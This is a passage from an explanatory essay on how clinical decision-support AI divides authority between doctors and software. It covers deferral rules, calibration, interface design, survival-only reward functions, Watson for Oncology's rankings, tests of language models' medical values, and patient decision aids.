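3. The system shows her the evidence for and against it, or the evidence that favours it over a particular rival.
4. She examines as many others as she wants, then decides. The system doesn't have to recommend anything.

One way to calculate the evidence is the "weight of evidence", which compares how often a finding occurs with and without the diagnosis:

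weight = log [ P(finding, if the diagnosis is right) / P(finding, if it is wrong) ]

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 60% of melanomas and 20% of other skin lesions have an irregular border, so the ratio is 3 and the weight, its natural logarithm, is about +1.1. A single even colour appears in 10% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions, so its ratio is one quarter and its weight is about −1.4. If the two features occur independently within each group, their weights can be added, and a lesion with both has a total weight of about −0.3, which counts slightly against melanoma.

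These weights leave out how common the disease is. If 2% of the lesions in a clinic are melanomas, an irregular border alone raises the probability of melanoma only to about 6%. A clinician who sees a strong bar in favour of melanoma could easily think the disease is much more likely than that.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind. The tool looks for recognisable visual features in an image and calculates how much they support or oppose each possible diagnosis. A web version lets users explore the evidence for different diagnoses of skin cancer.

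Tests of the approach have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people decided more accurately with weighted evidence than with either a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied on the AI less, although they were slightly more likely to ignore it when it could have helped. In the experiment reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), decisions didn't improve, and everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer. Many participants engaged with the evidence only superficially, so presenting both sides clearly doesn't ensure that people will weigh them. Experiments with specialists and higher stakes might turn out differently, but for now the benefit is uncertain and a clinic should expect slower decisions.

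The design can also fail when neither the clinician nor the system raises the right diagnosis, because the clinician then never sees the evidence for it. Having the system suggest more diagnoses would reduce this risk, but even a short list of suggestions starts to resemble a recommendation.

### The AI drafts and a doctor signs

A doctor who has to gather all the facts herself may not have time to lead many decisions. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a Google system that gathers them for her. The system, a restricted version of the medical chatbot AMIE, must have a physician's approval before giving a patient a diagnosis or treatment advice.

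1. The chatbot interviews the patient by text. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help to distinguish between them.
2. A separate program checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.
3. The chatbot summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
4. The system writes a note in four parts: what the patient reported, measurable findings, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
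5. A primary care physician reads the note beside the full transcript, in an interface called the clinician cockpit. She can edit any part of the note, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians didn't know whether a person or the AI had done each interview.

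The AI did the preparatory work well. Raters found no individual medical advice in 90% of its interviews, compared with 92% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 72% for the physicians. It also asked about more of the warning signs in each scenario than either group of clinicians. An automated rater judged its leading diagnosis correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53% for the physicians. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual task, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against using it to rank them.

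Overseeing the AI took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The physicians approved its message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. But their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43 (calculated from the published percentages).

Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons. The AI's drafts were good to begin with, so an edit had more room to make them worse. The physicians had no training in oversight, and some of their edits served purposes that the ratings didn't measure, such as billing. The physicians were consistently able to correct details that the AI had made up. Still, the results look a lot like those of experiments on review, where people correct some errors and introduce others.

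The physician is in the loop here rather than in front of it. She takes responsibility for the decision, but the AI has already written a diagnosis and plan when she opens the case. Its influence starts even earlier, because its provisional diagnoses determine what it asks the patient. In one case, the AI left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician can catch an omission like that if the pain is in the transcript, but the transcript won't contain answers to questions the AI didn't ask. In interviews, the overseeing physicians said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

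A small change to the cockpit would give the physician more of the lead. It could show only the patient's account and the findings at first, and reveal the AI's assessment and plan after she had written her own. Vedadi and colleagues didn't test this version. It would save less time, and the physician would still depend on the AI's interview.

Closer supervision takes more of doctors' time. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A general practitioner rates each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and takes over if necessary. This lets doctors catch problems during the conversation, but only while enough of them are available.

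### A rule for handing over cases

Having a doctor approve everything uses her time even on cases where she adds nothing. Under deferral, the AI handles some cases and passes the rest to a person. Designers usually group deferral with in-the-loop systems, because the machine goes first and the person responds. But no one reviews the AI's answers in the cases it handles itself.

For each case, the system estimates how likely the AI is to be wrong and hands the case over if

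AI's error rate × harm of an error > person's error rate × harm of an error + cost of the person's time

To decide whether to defer a case to a person, a system has to measure the harm from errors and the person's time on the same scale. Suppose an error causes 100 units of harm and the person's time counts as 2 units. If the AI errs in 8% of such cases and the person in 5%, the expected loss is 8 units for the AI and 5 + 2 = 7 for the person, so the system should defer. If the AI errs in only 6% of cases, its expected loss is 6 units and it should keep the case. The two options are equal when the AI's error rate is 7%.

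The threshold depends on how much harm an error causes. If an error causes 1,000 units of harm, the person's time matters much less, and the system should defer to the person whenever the AI's error rate is above 5.2%. If an error causes only 20 units, the threshold rises to 15%.

The person's error rate must be her rate on the cases the AI hands over, because cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. If she errs in 12% of these cases, handing one over has an expected loss of 14 units, so the AI should keep the case even if its own error rate is 8%.

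Vedadi and colleagues also describe ASHABot, a real system that uses deferral. It is a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India. If it can't answer a worker's question, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. The worker waits longer for that answer, but the nurse-midwives don't have to answer every routine question.

The rule works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, which means that among cases where it reports an 8% chance of error, about 8% of its answers are wrong. If it reports 4% for a group of cases but is wrong in 20% of them, the system leaves them to the AI because 4 is less than 7. Each case carries an expected harm of 20, compared with 7 if a person had handled it. The opposite mistake wastes time. If the AI reports 12% but is wrong in only 4% of cases, the system sends them to a person, even though 7 is more than the expected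 harm of 4 from leaving them to the AI.

An AI's stated confidence can also be right on average but wrong for some patients. For example, an AI might report a 6% chance of error for everyone and have an overall error rate of exactly 6%, but be wrong 2% of the time for four fifths of patients and 22% of the time for the rest. The system would then handle every case itself, including the fifth that it should hand over to a person.

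*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) gives an example of poor calibration in mental health. The researchers built a simulated diagnostic dashboard for psychologists, using 276 recorded interviews, and adjusted its predicted risks to match how often each condition occurred. For depression, the average gap between predicted and actual risk fell from about 13 percentage points to 3. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the gap was still 17 points because few people in the data had the condition, and the model continued to underestimate the risk. A deferral rule that used these predictions could leave a patient with PTSD to the model instead of passing the case to a clinician.

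That kind of error is hard to discover because no person looks at the patients it affects. A hospital that uses deferral therefore needs people to check a sample of the cases that the AI keeps, which takes more of their time.

A related approach leaves every decision with the person and varies the help she gets. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that learns what kind of help each person needs on each type of case. It might show one radiologist a model's prediction, another the opinion of senior colleagues, and a third nothing. After each decision, it records whether the person was right and updates its estimate of what would help her next time.

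Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people on image recognition and general knowledge questions, and found it useful when people benefited from different support on different tasks. Modiste can learn only if it gets prompt feedback on which answers were correct, as it did in these experiments. In a hospital, the right diagnosis may take months to emerge, and some never do. While the tool is still learning, it may also withhold support from someone who needs it.

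### Defaults, effort and colour

Two systems can follow the same steps and still give people different amounts of control, because small features of the screen, such as the order of a list, affect what people do. In the heart-attack scenario, six of the eight pilots with continuous support considered only the first airport in the table. The system had recommended nothing, but it sorted the airports by flying time by default, which was sensible for a medical emergency. A list of treatments sorted by survival could steer a doctor in the same way, even if the system recommended none of them.

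Designers also choose which action takes more effort. In SimClinician, a psychologist can confirm the AI's assessment with one click but needs an extra step to override it. Cenacchi and colleagues report that adding one click to overrides raised acceptance of the AI's assessments by 22.9 percentage points.

However, the "clinicians" were programs that confirmed, overrode or postponed decisions according to set probabilities. When an override had a low enough probability, the program changed it to a confirmation. The increase therefore reflects a rule the researchers wrote and can't show how much real psychologists would change their behaviour. There is some evidence from real hospitals that a stronger kind of friction works. Cenacchi and colleagues cite research in which requiring doctors to justify exceptions reduced inappropriate prescribing.

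The extra step, which they describe as a guardrail that improves safety, makes decisions safer only if most of the overrides it prevents would have been mistakes. The simulation measured how often the programs accepted the AI's assessment, but not whether they were right to accept it.

A fairer design would require the same effort to accept the AI's recommendation as to override it, but this takes much longer if doctors have to write a reason each time. If a doctor reviews 60 cases a day, overrides the AI in six and needs 20 seconds to write a reason, justifying only the overrides takes two minutes a day, while justifying every decision takes 20 minutes. A hospital that wants to save time therefore has an incentive to require reasons only for overrides, which favours the AI. Doctors who have to write 60 reasons a day may also start to paste in the same one.

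The way a system displays uncertainty can also shift authority. The red flag on the dog X-rays and the red highlight on Berlin's runway both turned a matter of degree into a warning. A number leaves more of the judgement to the user, but she has to know what it covers. The pilots couldn't have judged traffic from a high confidence score for Hanover, because the calculation didn't include it. In *Beyond Recommendations*, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the system had taken into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. For these pilots, a list of what the system had left out might have been more useful than an explanation of its reasoning. The list would need to appear beside the recommendation, since six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover despite a general warning at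 the start of the study.

Finally, designers decide what the software records. SimClinician logs the AI's assessment, the clinician's action and the final result, while the AMIE study kept each note before and after editing. Both records show where a clinician departed from the AI, but not what she thought before she saw its answer. To record that, designers can add a field that she must fill in before the AI's assessment appears.

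## How does quality of life drop out of an AI recommendation?

A record of the doctor's first judgement can reveal that she disagreed with the software. But if her judgement and the software's recommendation were both aimed at survival, they may have agreed on a treatment the patient wouldn't want. Quality of life can drop out at several points, from the data a hospital collects to the layout of the screen, and a reviewer may still find no errors in what she checks.

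### Two treatments in numbers

Suppose the 80-year-old woman with cancer would live for 24 months on average with intensive chemotherapy (treatment A) and 18 months with the gentler treatment (B). Health economists include quality of life by multiplying survival time by a weight, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state no better than being dead. Suppose she gives life on A a weight of 0.5 and life on B a weight of 0.8.

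| | A: chemotherapy | B: gentler treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 24 months | 18 months |
| Quality weight | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Quality-adjusted survival | 12 months | 14.4 months |

Treatment A ranks first by survival and treatment B ranks first by quality-adjusted survival, but neither ranking contains a mistake. An oncologist who checks the survival ranking against the trial results will find that A does add six months, so she will probably trust that ranking more.

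The better treatment also depends on who is choosing. If life on B has a weight of 0.8, A is better whenever its weight is above 0.6, because 24 × 0.6 = 14.4, which equals B's total. Another woman with the same tumour, who lives with her daughter and doesn't mind hospital visits, might give A a weight of 0.7. That makes 16.8 quality-adjusted months, so she should prefer chemotherapy. Software that used 0.5 for everyone would give her the wrong advice.

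To find such weights, researchers ask people what they would give up for better health. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual methods. In a time trade-off, the woman says how much time in good health she would value as much as a longer time in worse health. A weight of 0.5 means 24 months on A are worth 12 healthy months to her. In a standard gamble, she chooses between life on A for certain and a gamble that gives her either good health for the same length of time or death. The interviewer changes the odds until she has no preference. If that happens at a 50% chance of good health, the weight is 0.5. The two methods can give different weights, since someone who hates risk may refuse the gamble even if she thinks life on A would be miserable.

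Yu and colleagues point out that the answers depend on how the interviewer frames the question. Interviews also take time, so analysts often use average weights from population surveys, which may not fit the individual patient.

The multiplication itself is also open to objection, because it treats months with the same weight as interchangeable. Suppose A has a weight of 0.3 for the first six months and 0.7 for the next 18. The total is 14.4, the same as for B, but a woman who hopes to attend a wedding in 20 months has a good reason to choose A. The method also assumes that enough extra time can make up for any loss. With a weight of 0.5, A would overtake B if it offered 29 months, but the woman might refuse to leave her flat however many extra months it offered. Staying there would then be a requirement for her, which a weight can't express.

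Critics consider it discriminatory to use these weights to divide a budget between patients, because an extra year for someone whose permanent disability has a weight of 0.6 would count for less than an extra year for someone in full health. That problem doesn't arise when one woman compares two treatments for herself. Even rough weights are useful to her because they show that the ranking depends on what she values.

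### What the hospital records

Hospitals record deaths routinely, and a death means the same thing in every database. Someone has to ask the patient, probably more than once, to record pain, independence or time at home. Developers who build a system from existing records therefore have much more data on patients' survival than on their quality of life.

The AI Clinician shows how far the data can shape a system's aim. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented the system in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The researchers used 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments.

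The researchers built the system using records that showed whether patients were alive after 90 days. The records they tested it on, from 128 other hospitals, lacked this information, so they counted deaths in hospital instead. A patient who went home and died a week later therefore counted as a survivor. Records that lack even 90-day survival are unlikely to show whether patients could dress themselves again.

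Other systems draw on richer records. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments, took its facts from the patient's file. According to a description reproduced in *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020), these included the patient's age, the type and stage of cancer, test results, other illnesses and notes from earlier visits. Watson then prompted the doctor to verify the facts and add any other relevant ones.

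A patient's wish to stay at home could be in an old note, or a doctor who already knew about it could add it. But nothing on the software's list would prompt her to ask what the patient wants, and the wish changes nothing unless the software can use it in the ranking.

### Survival as the reward

The AI Clinician learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which software works out which actions earn the most reward. Its reward was survival.

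1. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 states.
2. They defined 25 possible treatments by combining five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors.
3. Each patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.
4. The software calculated which treatment in each state led to the highest expected reward.

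Leaving aside a small discount for later rewards, a treatment with a probability *p* of survival has an expected reward of

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100

A treatment with an 80% chance of survival scores 60, and one with an 81% chance scores 62. The AI recommends the second even if it leaves most survivors unable to live alone, because every survivor counts for the same 100 points.

Komorowski and colleagues also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. This made technical sense, because the software might otherwise have learned that stopping the drugs was a way to treat sepsis. But it also removed the patients whose care most clearly had an aim other than survival.

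Survival is a more reasonable proxy objective for sepsis than for the woman's cancer. Most people with a sudden, treatable infection want to live through it, and choosing between fluids and vasopressors rarely means choosing between extra months of life and independence. Komorowski and colleagues also expected physicians to keep making their own judgements about treatment.

Researchers still commonly train treatment systems by rewarding patient survival. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a reward based only on survival as a widely used baseline, and tries to learn a broader objective from clinical notes. The sepsis system in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) earns 15 points if the patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies. It also loses 10 points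 for breaking treatment guidelines and smaller amounts if organ failure or blood lactate worsens. It loses 0.125 points for each one-point rise in the organ-failure score, so the 30-point difference between survival and death equals 240 such rises. None of these rewards or penalties covers the patient's life after the illness.

*medR* (2026) warns that simply maximising survival "may move the patient away from wellbeing", but its main objection is that survival is an unreliable guide to which treatments work. A strong patient may survive bad treatment, and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. The paper's method therefore rewards short-term improvements in the patient's physiology, but survival is still the final test of whether that reward produces good treatment.

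A doctor at the bedside sees only the recommended dose. She can compare it with the patient's blood pressure, but she can't tell from the dose what the software was rewarded for. A hospital committee is in a much better position to notice that the reward leaves out quality of life, because the reward is easy to find in the technical paper and the committee can check it before buying the system.

### Guidelines that share the omission

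A doctor who doubts an AI recommendation will often compare it with a clinical guideline, but the guideline may leave out quality of life for the same reason the software does. Chen and Gale explain in *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* that cancer trials typically measure overall survival or progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies. Guidelines then rest on the assumption that people value these outcomes most. Many patients may care more about quality of life or avoiding pain, and some would accept a shorter life if it meant less time in hospitals and clinics.

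If the software and the guideline rely on the same trials, their agreement is hardly independent evidence. Comparing the recommendation with the guideline can expose a wrong dose or an outdated drug, but it can't show that the patient would have chosen a different treatment aim, and it may still reassure the doctor that the recommendation is sound.

Quality of life can also drop out when no software is involved. Chen and Gale describe an earlier study of breast cancer treatment in which physicians said they needed about 15 facts before recommending a therapy, but an analysis of their answers found that they used three or four at most. An AI system trained on such decisions could learn to ignore the same facts.

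In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*, Chen and Gale put the oncologist in the loop. An "AI Doc" drafts a prescription, and she accepts, changes or rejects it.

### Watson's ranking and the argument about it

Watson for Oncology sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back. Doctors could also look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

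McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that this kind of ranking threatens shared decision-making. Ranking treatments requires deciding what makes one better than another. Watson's developers chose disease-free survival for every patient, including those who would give up some time for an easier life. This value judgement was fixed, and patients and doctors could easily miss it because it came in the form of a medical ranking. McDougall feared a return to paternalism, with "computer knows best" in place of "doctor knows best". But she thought software that could respond to each patient's goals could support shared decisions.

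The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in the same journal that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how large datasets could make medicine more personal, and failed to separate advice from decisions.

The first objection doesn't affect her main point, since a printed table sorted by survival would impose the same value. The second is partly right. More data could better predict how long the woman would live on each treatment, and data about what similar patients chose might suggest what she wants. But a better survival estimate still measures only survival, and she may want something different from what similar patients chose.

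Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions is more serious. Watson didn't prescribe anything, so the oncologist and the patient could ignore the ranking. But in a later chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues acknowledge that Watson supports the choice of treatment partly by producing its own list of answers. They describe a continuum from doctors who give that list very little weight to doctors who let it determine the treatment. The experiments on anchoring and automation bias suggest that advice often influences a decision even when people are free to reject it. A weaker form of McDougall's worry therefore remains, that the ranking pushes patients towards a value without forcing it on them.

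Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose a way to measure that push. Researchers already evaluate patient decision aids, such as leaflets that compare treatments, by value-congruence, or how well people's choices match what they say they value. Researchers could use the same measure to check whether patients whose doctors use Watson get treatments that suit them. The article is conceptual and does not report such a test.

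A reviewer had a better chance of noticing the omission on the screen than at the earlier stages. An oncologist who knew that Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival could ask whether her patient cared about something else. According to *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, users could select a treatment to see its survival rate and how often it caused adverse effects. But the oncologist saw these figures after the ranking, and she still had to work out whether frequent vomiting and anaemia would prevent the woman from living alone.

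### Agreement with tumour boards

Researchers mostly tested Watson by checking how often it agreed with cancer specialists. In an early study in India, which Di Nucci and colleagues describe, agreement was 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. In another study, in Thailand, agreement was 83% overall.

These studies counted a case as agreement if the specialists' choice appeared in either the green or the amber group. If Watson had put chemotherapy in green and the gentler treatment in amber, the case would have counted as agreement whichever of the two the specialists chose. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether Watson ranked the treatments as the specialists would, and ranking them requires a value judgement.

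At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists and other specialists meet to decide on a plan together. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviews 26 studies of Watson, whose agreement with tumour boards ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced cancer and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get.

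Tumour boards may have agreed with Watson less often about older patients because they gave more weight to frailty and quality of life than Watson did. But they may also have been wrongly pessimistic about older people or followed different guidelines, and agreement rates can't show which explanation is right. High agreement doesn't show that quality of life was properly considered either, since a board that never asked patients what they wanted could still agree with Watson every time.

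Still, the pattern suggests that leaving out a value such as quality of life can sometimes look like an error. If software recommended exhausting chemotherapy for a bedridden 95-year-old, most oncologists would object without needing to ask what she wanted. The 80-year-old is harder to protect because chemotherapy is a reasonable choice for someone like her.

### The values in a language model

No single line of code shows how a language model weighs survival against comfort. Yu and colleagues trace its values partly to the text that developers choose for training and partly to the people who write and rank example answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, only about 40 contractors did this work. The user's instructions also matter. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to assess growth hormone treatment for a short 14-year-old boy from the viewpoints of his physician, his insurer and his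 parents.

Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and one of Yu's co-authors, has called for a large international effort to collect data on such judgements. His Human Values Project aims to compare models' decisions with those of different communities, from rural India to Chinese and American cities, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, a study that Kohane co-wrote, tried to infer the values behind medical choices. They gave 12 language models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. The researchers labelled how each option affected four values: autonomy (respect for the patient's wishes), the patient's benefit, avoidance of harm, and justice. They then looked for the weights that best explained each participant's choices:

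log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of (weight × difference between the options)

If a model keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when another value favours the alternative, the method gives autonomy a high weight. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Each model, by contrast, usually gave the same answer all ten times it received a case. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of individual physicians' priorities. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

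These percentages are rough. When other physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians. The panel was also a small convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and newer models have replaced some of those tested. But every case stated what the patient or a representative wanted, so missing information can't explain why four models gave those wishes so little weight. The models' consistency makes this more serious, because a hospital chain that uses one model may push all its patients in the same direction, whereas a doctor with unusual priorities affects only her own patients, who can ask another doctor.

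Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested quality of life more directly. He gave four models two cases, one about cancer and one about heart disease, and added statements of what the patient preferred, such as quality of life over length of life. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its recommended treatment from 1 to 5. When the case included no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

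The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible change on Basu's index (he also reports 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the index). Where Basu could predict the direction of the change, the ratings moved that way in 62.5% to 100% of cases. When he required GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning about the case, its ratings changed slightly less than they had without the list.

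A small change doesn't always mean the model failed. A model whose rating starts at 2.0 can move down by only one point, and some treatments are right whether the patient cares more about comfort or survival. The ratings also came from the models themselves, Basu ran each test only once, and two cases are too few to show how models behave in general.

Even so, the result is a warning to anyone reviewing a model's explanation. If the model mentions the woman's flat and then recommends chemotherapy, the oncologist may conclude that it took the woman's wishes into account. The oncologist could run the case again without the preference to see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, she still has to find out whether chemotherapy suits the woman's aims or the model mentioned them without using them.

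## How is quality of life brought back into the decision?

The first chance to bring quality of life back into the decision comes before any software ranks the treatments, when someone can ask the patient what she wants. Hospitals have a well-tested tool for this, the patient decision aid, which may be a leaflet, a video or a website. At a minimum, it makes clear that there is a decision to make, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out which matter most to her. For the 80-year-old woman with cancer, an aid might list months of survival beside hospital visits and days of exhaustion, followed by a question about how much she cares about each.

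### Decision aids

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, covered 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Decision aids made people 75% more likely to reach an informed choice that matched their values than usual care, which ranged from general information to nothing. If 40 of every 100 patients would make such a choice without an aid, about 70 would do so with one. The 75% estimate comes from 21 of the trials, and the true increase could plausibly be between 44% and 113%.

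The evidence on knowledge is firmer. People who used a decision aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge test and were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Using an aid during the consultation lengthened it by about a minute and a half, while using one beforehand made no clear difference.

Decision aids didn't reduce regret, however. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, also notes that no study measured "preference-linked health outcomes". The woman would probably choose a treatment that suits her aims, but nobody has shown that she would spend more months in her flat as a result. The trials also compared aids with usual care rather than with an AI ranking, so they can't show how far patients keep to their stated preferences after seeing a ranking.

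According to Cochrane's *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, more than 90 clinical guidelines refer to the review, but actual use of decision aids varies widely. In *Introducing Decision Aids into Routine Prostate Cancer Care in The Netherlands*, 33 hospitals each adopted one of three aids, and 40% of eligible patients received one. The share ranged from less than 10% at some hospitals to more than 80% at others. It varied this much for all three aids, so the variation probably had more to do with how each hospital organised its work than with the aid. Patients were more satisfied with short or paper versions than with an elaborate online one.

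Official encouragement doesn't guarantee use either. According to *Shared Decision-Making Tools Implemented in the Electronic Health Record*, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid is slowly adopting standards for shared decisions in a few areas, including lung cancer screening. *Lung cancer screening completion among patients using decision aids* cites a study in which only 42% of screened patients had a shared decision in their records. Clinicians had used an aid in 56% of those cases, or about 23% of all screened patients.

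Even when a patient receives a decision aid, her answers may not inform the decision. *Peering into the black box* analysed 229 filmed consultations from six trials and found that clinicians carried out an average of 58% of the steps an aid called for. Patients knew more and had more say when clinicians carried out more of the steps. In *A decision aid is not the quick fix for improving shared decision-making*, a small study of advanced Parkinson's disease, nine patients completed an online exercise to clarify their values, but the neurologist or nurse discussed the resulting summary with only four.

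Scheduling a discussion of quality of life in advance may help. *Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making* (2026) describes a programme for parents of sick newborns that combined a chart of the baby's progress with scheduled planning meetings. Parents in the programme felt less conflicted about decisions and more involved in them than parents in the comparison group, although their babies were sicker at the start.

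### Rankings that follow the patient's aims

If software is to use a preference, someone has to turn it into a rule. One simple method is to let the patient set a limit, remove the treatments that break it, and rank the rest by survival. In an invented example, the woman has three options:

| Option | Average survival | Chance of living at home after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive chemotherapy | 24 months | 50% |
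| Gentler treatment | 18 months | 80% |
| Comfort care only | 9 months | 75% |

Without a limit, chemotherapy ranks first. If the woman wants at least a 70% chance of still living at home, chemotherapy is excluded and the gentler treatment ranks first. If she asks for 85%, no option qualifies. The software should then show her that, because relaxing the limit automatically would take the choice away from her. The method also depends on good estimates. If the true chance of living at home on chemotherapy were 70%, the software would have removed an option she was willing to consider.

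Commercial treatment pathways, which recommend drugs to oncologists for each kind of cancer, don't usually start from such limits. In AJMC's *Navigating the Intersection of AI, Clinical Pathways, and Value-Based Cancer Care* (2025), a pharmacist who works with the US Oncology Network explains that the network's pathways compare treatments' effectiveness and toxicity, then consider cost. Toxicity covers part of quality of life, but the same side effect may bother one patient much more than another.

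At the same meeting, David Jackman of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute suggested that AI could show how similar patients had fared on each treatment in a pathway and leave the choice to the physician. That would suit a human in front of the loop, provided the outcome data covered more than survival. The woman could tell a language model her preference in her own words, but Basu's tests suggest that its recommendation might change only a little.

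### Patients' own reports

To estimate a patient's chance of living at home or being in pain, a model needs data from earlier patients. Patient-reported outcomes are patients' own answers about their symptoms and daily lives. A model can use them as inputs to make a prediction, or as the target, which is what the model predicts or is designed to improve. A model that uses pain scores to predict death more accurately takes patient-reported outcomes as inputs, but it isn't designed to reduce pain.

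Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, found only 15 eligible studies of AI in the care of people with life-limiting illness. Nine were about identifying patients who needed palliative care, often by predicting death or decline. Only two measured quality of life with a dedicated questionnaire, although improving it is the main purpose of palliative care.

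The patients whose answers to quality-of-life questionnaires matter most are often unable to give them. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* (Goto, Barberio and Saligan, 2026) lists delirium, cognitive impairment, language barriers and general decline among the reasons. The missing answers can make a treatment look better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are doing well and would score 40 on a quality-of-life scale, while the other 40 are doing badly and would score 20. The true average is 32. If 48 of the first group and 10 of the second return the questionnaire, their average is about 36.6. A treatment that left more people too ill to reply could therefore score higher than a gentler one, and a model trained on the answers would learn to recommend it.

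Researchers are trying to get the missing information in other ways. Peerawong and colleagues describe software that picks out symptoms from recorded conversations and a trial with 999 cancer patients that estimated quality of life from wearable sensors. Goto and colleagues want to find markers of fatigue and similar symptoms in blood, but some of the studies they draw on are exploratory and have as few as 40 participants. A sensor could record that the woman walks less than she did in spring, but she would still have to say whether she minds.

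### A mortality prediction that prompts a conversation

Software can help bring a patient's values into the decision even if it doesn't represent those values. Researchers at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, used a model to find patients who might die soon, so that their oncologists would talk to them about what they wanted.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, report the first results. The trial ran from June to November 2019 with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinicians had already learned to hold a "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about how the patient understands her prognosis, what she hopes for and which treatments she would accept. The intervention repeated every week:

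1. On Thursday, the model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days, for everyone with an appointment in the following week.
2. Each clinician received an email with the number of conversations she had held in the past four weeks and a comparison with her colleagues.
3. The email linked to a list of up to six of her patients with the highest predicted risk, leaving out anyone below 10%.
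4. On the morning of the appointment, she received a text message reminding her to consider a conversation, unless she had opted out for that patient or someone had held one in the past two months.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design. All eight groups of clinics began with usual care, and every four weeks two more groups, in random order, started the intervention. The researchers could therefore compare clinics with and without the intervention in the same weeks and account for changes over time.

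The share of appointments that led to a documented conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2% among high-risk patients and from 1.3% to 4.6% among all patients. Clinicians also held more conversations with patients the model hadn't flagged, perhaps because they had got used to thinking about prognosis. The comparison was fairly demanding because clinicians had already been receiving weekly emails about their own and their colleagues' conversation numbers for about a year before the trial.

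Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the same trial to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. The increase lasted:

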